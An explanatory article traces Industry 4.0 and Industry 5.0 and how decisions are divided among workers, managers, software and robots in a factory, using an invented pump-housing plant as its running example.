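# From Industry 4.0 to Industry 5.0: dividing decisions between people, AI models and robots

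## Industry 4.0 and the decisions a factory makes

Industry 4.0 is a programme of networked, data-driven production in which machines and software take many decisions locally. It began in Germany in 2011 under the name Industrie 4.0. Industry 5.0 is the European Commission's vision, published in 2021, of an industry that serves workers, the environment and resilience as well as profit; it relies on much the same technology. A factory that follows either has to settle which decisions go to workers, which to managers, which to AI models and which to robots, and the answer affects both how well the place runs and whether anyone gets hurt. (For a machine, "deciding" means something modest: a computation picks one action out of several, and nobody approves it first.)

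The "4.0" refers to a fourth industrial revolution. *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013) dates the first to the end of the 18th century, when water and steam began to drive machinery such as the mechanical loom. The second came around the start of the 20th century with electrically powered mass production and its division of labour. The third began in the early 1970s with the use of electronics and IT. Its emblem is the Modicon 084 of 1969, the first programmable logic controller (a rugged computer that switches a machine's motors and valves). The fourth is based on cyber-physical systems, in which machinery is connected to sensors, software and a network so that computers can control physical work. This numbering is a convention, and Kagermann and colleagues acknowledge that the same development is called the "3rd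 Industrial Revolution" elsewhere. The fourth revolution was also named before many factories had adopted it. In a survey that three German trade associations ran in January 2013, 33 of 278 companies claimed to be putting Industry 4.0 into practice.

### The layers of factory control

Factories had computers at every level long before 2011. The levels differ mainly in how long a decision can take. The times given here are rough orders of magnitude and vary a good deal between plants.

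The machine controller is at the lowest level. It reads its sensors, runs its program, sets its outputs and starts again, typically every few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. Above it, a supervisory system collects and displays data from many controllers, raises alarms and lets an operator change settings such as temperature or feed rate. Decisions at this level take seconds to minutes. At the next level, production scheduling software, often with a planner, determines which order runs on which machine and when, over minutes, a shift or a few days. Business planning, at the top, covers purchasing, staffing levels and investment over weeks and months.

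People cannot take part in all of these decisions in the same way. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, and in that time a robot arm moving at one metre per second covers 25 centimetres, so nobody can approve a protective stop as it happens. A person can instead decide beforehand, by setting the speed, the distance and the conditions under which the controller halts the arm. In many other so-called machine decisions, the controller likewise applies rules that an engineer set long before.

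In the older arrangement, instructions travel down the layers and reports travel back up, through interfaces that engineers built one at a time. Industry 4.0 calls for "vertical integration", linking the IT systems of all the layers so that a single sensor's signal can reach the planning software. Kagermann and colleagues go further and argue that the factory's structure should no longer be fixed in advance. Engineers would write configuration rules, and software would use them to assemble a suitable arrangement of machines, data and connections for each case. Decisions can then move up or down the layers. Head office can look at data from one spindle, and software at the machine can choose the next job, which a planner used to do.

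### A plant that makes pump housings

This report uses an invented plant that makes cast-iron pump housings as its example throughout. A cobot (a collaborative robot that shares its workspace with people) loads rough castings into a machine tool, which bores them and cuts their faces flat. A safety controller monitors the area around the cobot and can stop it. A vision model, trained on photographs of good and bad housings, inspects the finished parts. A scheduling agent, for now an ordinary program with fixed rules, assigns orders to machines. An operator runs the cell, and a line leader is responsible for the whole line.

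Six decisions come up in this plant, and they span all the layers:

| Decision | Time to decide | Layer | Who or what usually takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Milliseconds | Machine control | The safety controller, or the operator with the emergency stop |
| Reject a part | About a second | Machine control | The vision model |
| Change a machine setting | Minutes | Supervisory system | The operator |
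| Resequence orders | Minutes to hours | Production scheduling | The scheduling agent |
| Assign tasks to workers | A shift | Production scheduling | The line leader |
| Buy another robot | Months | Business planning | The plant's management |

The speed of a decision is a poor guide to how serious its consequences are. Someone can lose a hand if the fastest decision in the table is wrong, while a mistake in the slowest loses money. The decisions also depend on one another. The vision model rejects a housing in a second, using a threshold someone set months earlier for how large a pore in the casting has to be to count as a defect. If that threshold is too strict, the plant scraps good housings, the order falls behind, the scheduling agent reshuffles the queue and the line leader has to send a worker to another cell.

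### From 2011 to the acatech report

The German government had been promoting the "Internet of Things and Services" (objects with network addresses, and services that run over the same network) since 2006. Industrie 4.0 became a separate initiative in 2011, and a working group from companies, universities and associations drew up recommendations. According to the *Industrie 4.0* page of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, the group presented a provisional version to two state secretaries on 2 October 2012 and handed the final report to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the Hannover trade fair on 8 April 2013. The next day, the associations for IT, machinery and electrical engineering founded the Plattform Industrie 4.0 to continue the work.

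The acatech report was primarily industrial policy. Kagermann and colleagues wanted Germany to be both the leading supplier of smart manufacturing equipment and the leading market for it, in response to competitors in Asia and American programmes for "advanced manufacturing". They promised customers variety, because a plant would be able to make a single item at a profit and accept changes to an order just before or even during manufacture.

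This is why an industrial strategy came to focus on who makes decisions. A plant that makes 10,000 identical housings a month can follow one plan, but a plant that makes 40 of one type, then 7 of another, and alters the last 3 because the customer called has to resequence all day. A central planner then becomes the bottleneck. To address this, acatech proposed a network of machines, robots, conveyors and warehouses that control themselves as the situation changes. Each product would carry the data on how to process it and, in some sectors, steer the stages of its own production "semi-autonomously". Employees would set the targets, configure the network and hand over routine tasks to it.

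### Decentralised decisions and escalation

The term soon came into wide use without an agreed meaning. Hermann, Pentek and Otto (2016) observed that there was no generally accepted understanding of Industry 4.0, which made it hard to discuss and to build. To develop one, they combined a quantitative text analysis with a qualitative review of the literature and arrived at four design principles.

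Interconnection means that machines, devices, sensors and people can exchange data. Information transparency means that sensor data feed a digital model of the plant, which gives context to the person or system making a decision. Technical assistance means that software helps people understand a situation and choose what to do, and that robots take over heavy or dangerous work. The principle of decentralised decisions matters most here. It means that each part of the system does its task as autonomously as it can and passes a decision to a higher level only when it meets an exception, a disturbance or conflicting goals. *Ensuring the Application of Industry 4.0 Design Principles by Using Reference Architectures* (Riedmann, Binder and Neureiter, 2024) still uses these four principles.

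Escalation means passing a decision upwards when set conditions are met. In the pump plant, when a boring tool wears down, the controller shifts it by a few hundredths of a millimetre to compensate, without notifying anyone, because nobody needs to know. An exception would be a batch from a new foundry whose castings score halfway between "accept" and "reject". A breakdown is a disturbance. Goals conflict when a rush order can only go out on time if a regular customer's order goes out late.

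The arrangement saves people's attention, as intended, but it can only escalate what it registers as an exception. Suppose the new castings have a flaw that was absent from the vision model's training photographs, and the model scores them as good. No escalation condition is met, so no one is called. Whoever writes those conditions in advance decides which problems the operator and the line leader hear about.

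### How machines bid for a job

All of this was possible before AI agents, which are programs built on a large pretrained model that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out. Manufacturing researchers had long been using the contract net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. The protocol follows fixed steps, starting when software acting for a job announces it to the machines. Software acting for each machine works out when that machine could do the job and sends a bid. The job's software compares the bids under a set rule and awards the contract. *Development of a Bidding Algorithm* (2007), a thesis from Middle East Technical University in Ankara, describes a system of this kind with "part agents" and "machine agents". Each bid states the earliest time the machine could finish.

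Suppose an order for 40 housings arrives at 08:00, due at 14:00, and three machine tools could take it. Each machine's bid is the time its current queue ends, plus the set-up time, plus 40 times the minutes it needs per housing.

| Machine | Queue ends | Set-up | Per housing | 40 housings | Bid (earliest finish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:30 | 10 min | 4 min | 160 min | 12:20 |
| B | 08:20 | 45 min | 6 min | 240 min | 13:05 |
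| C | 10:30 | none | 3.5 min | 140 min | 12:50 |

Machine A wins, although B is free first and C is the fastest. The exchange takes nine messages (three announcements, three bids, one award and two refusals), and this total grows only in proportion to the number of machines.

The winner depends on the award rule, though, and choosing that rule is a management decision, even if the rest of the process looks like a negotiation among machines. In the Ankara thesis, the first objective is to meet due dates and, if some parts must be late, to avoid delaying the high-priority ones. Balanced use of the machines comes second. All three bids here meet the 14:00 deadline, so a plant with those priorities could reasonably give the job to B if B has been idle for most of the week, and keep A free for something urgent.

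Suppose machine A, which won the job, breaks down at 10:40 with 15 housings finished and 25 to go. The job's software announces the remaining 25. B has meanwhile taken other work until 11:00 and bids 14:15. C is busy until 13:00 and bids 14:28. Neither bid meets the deadline, so the escalation condition is met and the line leader gets a message. She sees that the two machines could meet the deadline together, with B finishing 15 housings by 13:15 and C finishing 10 by 13:35. The protocol could not produce that answer because it awards each job to a single machine. A programmer could add a rule for splitting jobs, but some other case would then turn up that the rules do not cover.

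Rigidity has its advantages. Engineers can check a fixed protocol before they switch it on, and Demongodin and Hennet did so for negotiations between orders and resources: they modelled the protocol as a Petri net, a diagram of states and the transitions between them, in order to verify that it had the properties it needed. A working group of the Plattform Industrie 4.0 later proposed a common language for factory components with a set vocabulary, message structure and interaction protocols, and *Multi-agent systems to enable Industry 4.0* makes the case that software agents are well suited to using it. (AI agents that can change their own protocol are much harder to check in this way.)

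It is less certain how well bidding performs on a real shop floor, since the Ankara thesis used a virtual one. In *Agent-based Decentral Production Planning and Control*, Krockert, Matthes and Munkelt extended the negotiation to jobs that need several resources at once, such as a machine and a particular tool, but their evidence in its favour also comes from simulation. Simulation is a sensible way to compare scheduling methods but a weak test of escalation, because it contains only the disturbances its designers anticipated.

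### Workers in the Industry 4.0 programme

The acatech report on Industry 4.0 covers people as well as machines. Work organisation and training are two of its eight priority areas. A representative of the trade union confederation DGB sat in the working group, and Constanze Kurz of the metalworkers' union IG Metall was one of the core authors. The common complaint that Industry 4.0 was about machines and left people out is therefore wrong when stated that bluntly, although the Commission's case for Industry 5.0 draws on a version of it.

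Kagermann and colleagues also see risks for workers. They expect simple manual tasks to go on declining, and say it would be unacceptable for semi-skilled workers to lose out as a result. They warn that workers may feel a loss of control, and alienation, as work moves from physical objects to screens. They argue against a more extreme Taylorism (splitting work into small standard tasks and reserving the thinking for management), because complex and changing systems need employees with the power to decide. They write of a "human-centric approach to manufacturing", eight years before the Commission made "human-centric" a pillar of Industry 5.0.

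They point out that the same technology can control a person's work down to the last detail or give that person the information to make their own decisions. With nearly identical software, the scheduling agent in the pump plant could send the operator one instruction at a time with a countdown beside it, or it could show him the queue, the due dates and the three bids and let him pick.

A narrower complaint holds up. Kagermann and colleagues argue that technology does not determine the quality of work, but they assign that power to "the scientists and managers who model and implement smart factories" and leave out workers. They mention co-determination, the German system under which elected employee representatives share in certain company decisions, approvingly as part of a union strategy that "could point the way". But under work organisation they recommend only an expert working group,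 guidelines and reference projects, a regular dialogue between unions and employers, and an exchange of knowledge. None of these would settle whether the operator may overrule the schedule. The DGB's representative was also one of 31 ordinary members of the group behind the report, most of whom came from companies, business associations and technical universities. Kagermann and colleagues state in a footnote that they concentrate on technological innovation.

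They are ambivalent about surveillance too. They want companies to monitor employees' workload continuously to fit training and exercise into the working day. But they also note that machines and assistance systems could record data on employees' health, and they ask for data protection arrangements worked out with unions and works councils.

German labour sociologists took up the subject quickly and raised a different objection. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2014), in *Wandel von Produktionsarbeit* ("The transformation of production work"), reviewed older studies of automated plants and the few then available on intelligent systems. He describes Industry 4.0 as mainly a technological vision promoted by engineers, computer scientists, business associations and large equipment makers. Yet he also cites the acatech report in support of his own approach, which treats a factory as a socio-technical system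 whose technology, organisation and staff depend on one another. He argues that the technology leaves open where the future of work will fall between two poles.

One extreme is what he calls the polarised organisation, in which a small number of people with little or no discretion do standard monitoring, while highly qualified specialists deal with disturbances and take over some of the work of production management. The other is the swarm organisation, in which qualified workers of equal standing have no fixed tasks and organise themselves around whatever problem comes up, within goals and basic rules that management sets. One drawback is that simple jobs mostly disappear. Firms have less to change under the polarised form, because many high-tech plants already work roughly like that, and a firm that keeps it avoids experimenting with its organisation while also introducing new technology.

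How a plant is designed pushes it one way or the other. Under a technology-centred concept, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. Under a complementary concept, they divide the tasks according to the strengths and weaknesses of people and machines. Hirsch-Kreinsen agrees with researchers who argue that only the complementary concept can get the full benefit from an automated system. Ittermann et al. (2016) later built a framework for designing industrial work along such lines in *Social Manufacturing and Logistics*.

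His reason is that an operator who follows the process from a control room loses the vibrations, sounds and smells from which he used to judge the state of the machine. While the process runs smoothly, he also gets no practice in the skills he needs when it breaks down, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Escalation by exception therefore sends the hard cases to someone who is out of practice. The line leader could think of splitting the order between B and C because she knew both machines, and after some years of seeing only alarms she might no longer know them well enough to do so.

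Managers' decisions may change too. Hirsch-Kreinsen finds signs that decentralised control moves some planning from technical experts and production managers to the shop floor, where either software or skilled operators take it over. The process may also become too complex for managers to understand, and he reports a worry that they will resist the new systems for that reason. Other studies suggest instead that there will be more planning work at the top, with better data for controlling the work below. He acknowledges that in 2014 these were, at best, first assumptions. He was more confident that the factory without people, an idea from the 1980s debates on computer-integrated manufacturing, was technically and economically unrealistic, and that most plants would add the new systems gradually, in isolated areas among their existing machines and routines.

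## What Industry 5.0 adds

The document behind the term, the European Commission's *Industry 5.0* (2021), is a policy brief with no legal force. It has some 45 pages, about a quarter of which list research projects. Three staff members in the Commission's research directorate wrote it, and according to a notice at the front, their views do not necessarily reflect the Commission's. But the commissioner for research, Mariya Gabriel, signed the foreword, and the Commission has since used the concept as its own.

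The brief defines Industry 5.0 by industry's purpose, which should be to pursue social goals beyond jobs and growth, keep production within the planet's limits and put the worker's wellbeing "at the centre of the production process". Three core elements, now usually called pillars, follow from this definition.

Human-centricity means starting from people's needs and then asking what technology can do for them. The production process adapts to workers, for instance by guiding and training them, whereas until now they have had to keep adapting to new technology. The technology also must not infringe their rights to privacy, autonomy and dignity. Sustainability means using circular processes that reuse and recycle materials, and reducing waste, energy use and emissions. Resilience means that production can keep supplying necessities such as health care during a pandemic or a trade war.

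In the pump plant, management might set the cobot's working height for each operator, remelt rejected housings and approve a second foundry in case the first one fails. These aims can conflict. The second foundry may be farther away, which would increase freight and emissions. The Commission acknowledges one such conflict, between efficiency and resilience, since the cheapest supply chain may have a single point of failure, but it doesn't rank the pillars.

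### Complement or successor

The 2021 brief describes Industry 5.0 as complementing and extending Industry 4.0, not as a "chronological continuation" of it or an alternative to it. The European Commission, however, criticises how Industry 4.0 turned out. By its account, the German programme originally aimed to keep the number of production workers roughly stable and make production greener, but over the next ten years its focus shifted from social fairness and sustainability towards digital technology and AI that make production efficient and flexible.

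The Commission makes this charge of drift in a single sentence and cites no study of what Industry 4.0 projects did. The charge is still plausible, because the 2013 acatech report called for a human-centric approach but offered little that would have enforced one. *Przemysł 5.0* (2025), the Polish text of an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee, makes a similar complaint in more detail. The Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, says that the emphasis on automation led people to overlook missing skills, the risk of more intense work and the trouble older workers have with a constantly changing workplace.

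A year after the first brief, ESIR, an independent expert group that advises the Commission on the effects of research, went much further. In *Industry 5.0*, Dixson-Declève, Balland and colleagues (2022) want the new concept to "supersede" Industry 4.0, which they consider unfit for a climate crisis because it optimises the business models that caused the crisis. They reject shareholder primacy, write of a "post-capitalist world" and would judge companies by measures such as return on material assets and return on invested energy. They also propose an "Industry Stability Board", modelled on the body that sets rules for global finance, to identify the businesses whose failure to change would do the most damage. Those businesses would have to show progress on emissions and resilience to keep their access to credit and their licences.

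The ESIR group asks for Industry 4.0 to be superseded, yet one page later it describes Industry 5.0 as a broader context in which the Industry 4.0 approach "nests". The term "Industry 5.0" may therefore mean a modest supplement to the networked factory or an overhaul of the economy around it.

### Where the number came from

The term is older than either brief. Early writers, whose work the European Commission collects in an annex, used it to mean quite different things. Atwell proposed in 2017 to leave monotonous work to machines and creative work to people. Østergaard, chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sold robots that work beside people, argued in 2018 that customers' demand for individual products would require another industrial revolution. He pointed to a German carmaker that was giving people a larger role in its plants. Rada used the same name for the systematic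 prevention of waste. Nahavandi's article "Industry 5.0: A Human-Centric Solution" (2019) is the closest to the Commission's version, and the annex cites it for the idea of raising productivity without removing people from manufacturing.

The other related concept is Japan's Society 5.0, which dates from 2016, when it appeared in the government's science and technology plan and was also presented by the business federation Keidanren. The name refers to a fifth kind of society, following those based on hunting and gathering, farming, industry and information. In this fifth society, AI, robots and connected devices serve each citizen's benefit and convenience, in health care and daily life as much as in factories. The European Economic and Social Committee says that Society 5.0 inspired Industry 5.0, and links the Japanese idea to the country's early experience of an ageing population and a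 less productive economy.

Industry 5.0 and Japan's Society 5.0 are numbered on different scales. The Japanese series starts in prehistory, and its Society 3.0 stage covers the first industrial revolution, the second and part of the third. The matching numbers are therefore no evidence that factories and societies have reached the same stage.

### The case for steering technology

The reasoning of the two briefs comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

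1. People choose the direction that industrial technology takes.
2. A choice by profit alone leaves out costs to workers and to the environment.
3. Public policy can redirect the choice.

Therefore, firms should design production around human needs.

Competition narrows a firm's choice of technology, but seldom to a single option. If a competitor's automated line makes housings for a tenth less, the manager of the pump plant has to match it or lose orders. But the same technology can support very different ways of organising work, as Hirsch-Kreinsen argued about Industry 4.0. The European Commission also reports that European industry ranges from state-of-the-art lines to small businesses that keep their client records on paper cards. Such different firms could hardly coexist if the market dictated a single technology, although some no doubt survive only because nobody competes with them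 on price. Dixson-Declève and colleagues expect Europe's industry either to digitalise or to disappear, which leaves firms little choice about whether to digitalise but leaves open how they do it.

A numerical example illustrates the second premise. Suppose the pump plant could gain €40,000 a year by cutting out the operators' short pauses, but the extra strain caused back injuries costing €60,000 a year. If the plant paid €15,000 of that in sick pay and insurance, and the operators and the health system paid the rest, a manager who looked only at profit would choose the faster pace because the plant would gain €25,000 a year, even though the plant, the operators and the health system would together be €20,000 worse off.

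Firms already bear some of these costs, and the Commission argues that treating workers well pays. It cites an estimate that each dollar spent on treating common mental disorders returns four in better health and productivity. It also cites a survey in which 75% of millennials said they would take a pay cut to work for a socially responsible company, though such answers are weak evidence of what people would accept. Even if wellbeing is profitable, a profit-seeking firm may need a new vision to pursue it, partly because the returns may not go to the employer who paid for the treatment. A manager judged on this year's results may also pass up a gain that arrives in five years. The premise matters most in cases like the back injuries, where treating workers decently costs the firm money, and the Commission says much less about those cases.

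Policy's ability to redirect the choice is more doubtful. The research directorate can fund research, but the 2021 brief concedes that taxation, education, energy and social policy lie outside the directorate's remit. A government with all those powers would still face competitors abroad. The Commission admits that the investments could temporarily make European industries less competitive against those that have not yet invested. It proposes to time and coordinate the investments carefully, and believes that staying out of the transition is riskier in the long run. It doesn't estimate how long the loss of competitiveness would last or how many firms could survive it.

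Dixson-Declève and colleagues have a more concrete reply. They want checks on the whole supply chain of any product that enters the EU's single market, and they support a carbon charge at the border, so that importers would face similar costs. These measures would protect the pump plant's sales in Germany, but in Brazil the plant would still compete against others that bear none of those costs.

Someone could accept all three premises and still dispute the conclusion. An economist might ask governments only to tax the harm and make firms liable for it, leaving firms to design their factories. That approach suits emissions better than dignity or privacy. The Commission insists that technological progress must not put workers' autonomy, dignity, privacy or health at risk "at any stage", which amounts to a minimum standard that no saving can justify breaching. Meeting that standard requires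 much less than designing a factory around human needs. Somebody also has to decide between people's needs when they conflict, as when the operator wants predictable breaks and a hospital waiting for its pump wants the housing today.

### Three meanings of "human-centric"

"Human-centric" can mean three things. It can mean that workers are beneficiaries of a plant that engineers design for their health and comfort, with or without consulting them. It can mean that workers are participants who help design and introduce the technology. Or it can mean that they are decision-makers, with the power to decide something the software would otherwise decide.

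The operator in the pump plant benefits when the cobot takes over lifting heavy castings. He participates when he tries out several versions of the scheduling screen and the engineers adopt the one he prefers. He makes decisions when he can put the hospital's order first and the scheduling agent has to comply. A plant can offer any one of these without the others. For example, a screen that operators helped to design may still only give them orders.

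The European Commission is firmly committed to workers benefiting from Industry 5.0, and its definition includes their wellbeing. In the chapter on workers, it asks employers to treat them as an investment rather than a cost, to give mental health the same weight as physical health, and to let robots take over dangerous and repetitive tasks. It also borrows the "Operator 4.0" typology, a list of ways to extend a worker's abilities with devices such as exoskeletons.

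The brief also commits to worker participation, though loosely. It says workers should be closely involved in designing and deploying new technology, including robots and AI, and a later chapter on policy calls for involving them in every step of the transition. It does not explain how. It does not mention works councils or require employers to wait until workers have had their say, so a single questionnaire could count as involvement. The Commission's own preparations also set a weak example. The participants at its two workshops on the concept, in July 2020, came from research and technology organisations and funding agencies, and the brief lists raising awareness among unions and employers' associations as a next step.

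The best illustration in the brief is Factory2Fit, an EU-funded project that built a virtual factory, where workers and others tested and developed ideas together, and a dashboard that gave workers personal feedback on their achievements and wellbeing. The Commission reports that the first results show a positive effect on both productivity and wellbeing, but gives no figures. The workers gained influence over the production process "through virtual means", which is participation in design. The brief includes no information on whether any of them could later overrule the real factory's software.

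The Commission never states who decides when a worker and a machine disagree, even in its chapters on workers and on policy. It comes closest when it demands that every worker be able to receive an explanation of an algorithmic decision, and to give feedback if a tool violates workers' dignity. Suppose the scheduling agent also assigned people to stations and kept sending the same worker to the hottest cell. She could find out why and object, but the explanation would help her only if someone had the power to reverse the assignment, and the Commission names no one. It also says people need a basic understanding of AI to remain in control of it, but a worker can understand a system and still have no say over it.

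"Autonomy" looks more promising because the Commission lists it among workers' fundamental rights, but the Commission doesn't define it. *Industry 5.0 use cases development framework* (2024), a research article, draws on an older definition of a worker's autonomy as control over such things as the method, pace, scheduling and goals of the job. Under that definition, the operator's rights would include some say over which housing to bore next. The brief is consistent with this reading but doesn't commit the Commission to it.

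Many researchers have assumed the stronger meaning. According to the same article, many experts see putting people at the centre of decision-making as the key element of Industry 5.0. But there was little evidence to draw on, and the article's review found that researchers had yet to explore how new technology changes decisions at the operational level. It names two recent studies of the effect on employees. One varied how powerful an AI was and measured the operator's engagement, stress and mental load, and the other added augmented reality to the same set-up. Stress is worth measuring, but low stress doesn't show that operators are still making decisions, since they may be relaxed because they have stopped making them.

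The ESIR group is stronger on participation. Dixson-Declève and colleagues want unions to ensure that workers help to shape the new economy instead of having it handed down to them, and they call for social dialogue at every level from the company upwards. The tables in their action plan assign each task to groups such as industry, government, investors and NGOs. Workers and unions do not appear, unless "civil society" or "stakeholders" includes them. Unions have made demands of their own, and industriAll Europe's *Industry 5.0* (2024) argues that the outcome for workers depends on how law and collective bargaining shape the technology.

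The gap matters because a plant could improve working conditions while leaving its workers less to decide. The pump plant's operator could have a cobot at the perfect height, a quiet cell and a wellbeing dashboard, but no choice about anything he does during his shift. The European Economic and Social Committee, which supports Industry 5.0, warns that more precise planning and more efficient workflows may reduce workers' autonomy until their job is to carry out instructions from digital systems, as already happens in highly automated logistics.

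### Industry 4.0 and Industry 5.0 compared

| | Industry 4.0 | Industry 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Efficient and flexible production, down to single items at a profit | Prosperity for workers, society and the environment as well as investors |
| Role of people | Set targets, configure the network, handle exceptions | Benefit from the technology and take part in designing it |
| Default decision-maker | Machines and software, which escalate exceptions to people | Not stated |
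| Measure of success | Productivity, cost, speed of delivery | Wellbeing, environmental impact and resilience alongside economic performance |

The table simplifies some differences. The founders of Industry 4.0 also wanted good jobs and greener production, so the aims in the Commission's vision differ more from those of Industry 4.0 as firms practised it than from those in its founding document. Dixson-Declève and colleagues have their own comparison table, in which Industry 4.0 ultimately serves to minimise costs and maximise shareholders' profit. They credit Industry 5.0 with empowering workers "through the use of digital devices", and their table has no entry for who decides on the factory floor.

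A plant that adopts the three pillars and changes nothing else will leave its machines and software making the decisions they were already configured to make. If management wants the operator to choose the next job, it has to find the reasons and rules for that elsewhere, because the pillars don't provide them.

### What the EU had done by 2026

Most of the work so far consists of meetings, pilots and research funding. The European Commission's current web page, *Industry 5.0*, describes a Community of Practice that began on 16 November 2023 and has more than 350 members. Companies, universities, public authorities, unions and investors use it to exchange experience. Over 120 members met in Brussels on 20 March 2026 and saw a prototype of a learning and assessment tool that lets an organisation check its performance on the three pillars at different stages of production.

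A prototype is little to show for five years, and the lack of agreed indicators explains some of the delay. In 2022 the ESIR group asked for indicators of progress in every industrial ecosystem. In February 2025 the Commission published a pilot study that looked for existing indicators to use in a future framework and tested them in two sectors, the car industry and energy-intensive industries. Until such a framework exists, outsiders have no agreed way to check a company's claim that its factory is "5.0".

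The Commission also says it has built important elements of Industry 5.0 into larger policies, including its approach to AI, its skills programme and the Green Deal. Some of those policies contain binding law, but that law would apply to factories even without the Industry 5.0 label. For 2026 and 2027, the Commission's page lists funding for independent experts who will monitor industrial research projects and may also advise on Industry 5.0.

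The Commission's emphasis has shifted towards competitiveness. In 2021 it presented competitiveness partly as something early investors might lose for a while. On its current page, the Commission says Industry 5.0 increases competitiveness, helps Europe compete for talent and investment, and contributes to defence and security. *System innovation experimentation for Industry 5.0 (IA)*, a 2025 call for research proposals on CORDIS, goes further and defines Industry 5.0 as a framework for economic and environmental resilience and for the "sustainable competitiveness" of EU industries. That definition leaves out workers, and the rest of the call mentions them mainly in terms of skills to develop and talent to attract. This looks rather like the drift the Commission had criticised in Industry 4.0. One funding call is little evidence, though, and workers' wellbeing, skills and empowerment still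 come first among the three priorities on the Commission's current page.

There is little evidence yet of how companies apply Industry 5.0 in practice. *Driving Industry 5.0 Success* (2025), a preprint from an EU-funded project that studies how European companies apply its principles, offers what it calls first consolidated insights. In The Irish Times (2025), a researcher who drew on work by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, said that few companies had worked out how to make people and machines collaborate well in practice. She attributed manufacturers' hesitation to the precision they need from AI, the size of the investment and the need to rethink whole workflows.

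### A label without a revolution

A common criticism of the term "Industry 5.0" is that there is no identifiable revolution behind it. The fourth industrial revolution was also named in advance, but its name referred to a technology, while "Industry 5.0" refers to a set of values.

In October 2024, the European Economic and Social Committee adopted an opinion endorsing much of this criticism, by 248 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions. The Committee sees Industry 5.0 as a continuation of the digital revolution with a new emphasis, not a new industrial revolution, and says that large-scale implementation has not begun. It wants the concept developed further and the facts separated from promotional claims. It also asks for an assessment of Industry 4.0 first, because Industry 4.0 is still far from widespread. The opinion nonetheless supports the Commission's vision.

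Critics can also point to the technology. The July 2020 workshops identified six categories of enabling technology, including AI, digital twins (software models that mirror a real machine or plant) and systems for storing and analysing data. All three were already standard parts of Industry 4.0. The older label might also have covered the new aims. The reading list accompanying the European Economic and Social Committee's *Industry 5.0* includes a 2022 paper on resilience that the Plattform Industrie 4.0 published under the Industry 4.0 label.

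The Commission can answer that it never claimed a revolution, which is true of the 2021 brief. The ESIR group can't say this as easily. Dixson-Declève and colleagues deny that Industry 5.0 is a technological leap, but they demand that it be a "truly innovative industrial revolution" and more than a software update of Industry 4.0. They seem to mean a revolution in what companies are for. Such a change would justify the new number if it happened, but a policy brief can't bring it about.

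The Industry 5.0 label can be useful even if it does not describe a revolution. The pump plant's measures for the three pillars were ergonomics, recycling and a second supplier, all of which are older ideas. Grouping them as Industry 5.0 adds the claim that they belong together and gives officials a reason to favour projects that attempt all three. The label has already influenced where some research money goes and brought several hundred organisations into one network. It may have more effect if the assessment tool ends up including criteria that a plant can fail to meet.

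## Human-machine symbiosis

Human-machine symbiosis is a partnership in which a person and a machine adapt to each other and do better together than either would alone. A factory that achieved it would have less need to choose between the operator's judgement and the software's, because the best decisions would come from combining them.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example is the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree's ovary. Licklider wanted people and computers to work together just as closely to think through problems and control complex situations.

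He had kept a log of his own work in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs and converted other people's measurements to a common scale, and once calculated for several hours before he could learn what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that one person was a poor sample, but he drew from the log a possible division of work. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and deal with very unlikely events, while computers would do the routine work between decisions. Computers would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a "clearly secondary" role. These roles have since partly swapped. The vision model in the pump plant does only pattern-matching, and its decision on a housing usually stands.

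Licklider excluded from symbiosis machines that merely extend a person's arm or eye. He also excluded systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, in which the operators do whatever proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic". An Industry 4.0 plant whose operator only handles escalated exceptions comes close to this description. It would be nearer to symbiosis if the operator also set goals and criteria, such as the vision model's threshold for defects.

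Licklider expected symbiosis to be temporary, because machines would eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that by 1980 machines could do much problem-solving of military significance alone. He reckoned this left about 15 years to use symbiosis, but allowed that it might be "10 or 500". The estimate was far too early, but it rested on a sound premise, that a partnership is worth having only while each partner contributes something the other lacks.

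### Operator 4.0

In 2016, *Towards an Operator 4.0 Typology*, by Romero, Stahre and colleagues, applied the idea of human-machine symbiosis to factory work. It describes an "Operator 4.0", a skilled worker who cooperates with robots and gets help from machines "as and if needed". The goal is "human-automation symbiosis", and one means of reaching it is adaptive automation, which changes how much the machine does as conditions change.

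Five EU-funded factory projects, including Factory2Fit, later used a version of the typology. *Knowledge-workers and operators*, a page by the European manufacturing research association EFFRA, lists the types in this version as augmented and virtual workers (who see instructions or simulations through a headset), social workers (connected to colleagues over a network), collaborative workers (with cobots), super-strong workers (with exoskeletons), healthy and happy workers (with sensors that track strain), and smarter and analytical workers (with software assistants and live data).

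Much of this is equipment that extends a person's abilities, which Licklider distinguished from symbiosis. Wuest, Romero and Stahre (2017), in *Introducing 'Operator 4.0,' a tech-augmented human worker*, come closer to his idea of symbiosis when they ask for technology that uses the strengths of both human and machine. One example, in a copy of their article on the website Innovation Toronto, is a system that reminds truck drivers to take their scheduled breaks. Drivers will welcome such a reminder only if they agree that they need it. The phrase "as and if needed" leaves open whether the worker, the employer or the software decides when help is needed.

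### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

Robotics researchers have also written about "symbiotic" human-robot collaboration. It is easy to confuse this with the ordinary terms for how people and robots share a workplace. Definitions vary from author to author, but a common version has three types:

- In coexistence, a person and a robot work near each other without a fence, each in their own area.
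- In cooperation, they use the same area for a common job but do separate steps, often in turn.
- In collaboration, they work on the same part at the same time and have to respond to each other's movements.

In the pump plant, the operator and the cobot coexist when he measures finished housings at a bench while the cobot loads castings two metres away. They cooperate when he puts a casting on a table and steps back, and the cobot picks it up. They collaborate when the cobot carries the weight of a housing and he guides it by hand onto its fixture.

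These terms describe distance, timing and contact. They are very important for safety, but they don't indicate whether a person and a machine do better work together than either would alone. An operator and a cobot holding the same housing may be slower than an operator with a hoist. A vision model on a server shares no workspace with an inspector, yet the two might catch each other's mistakes.

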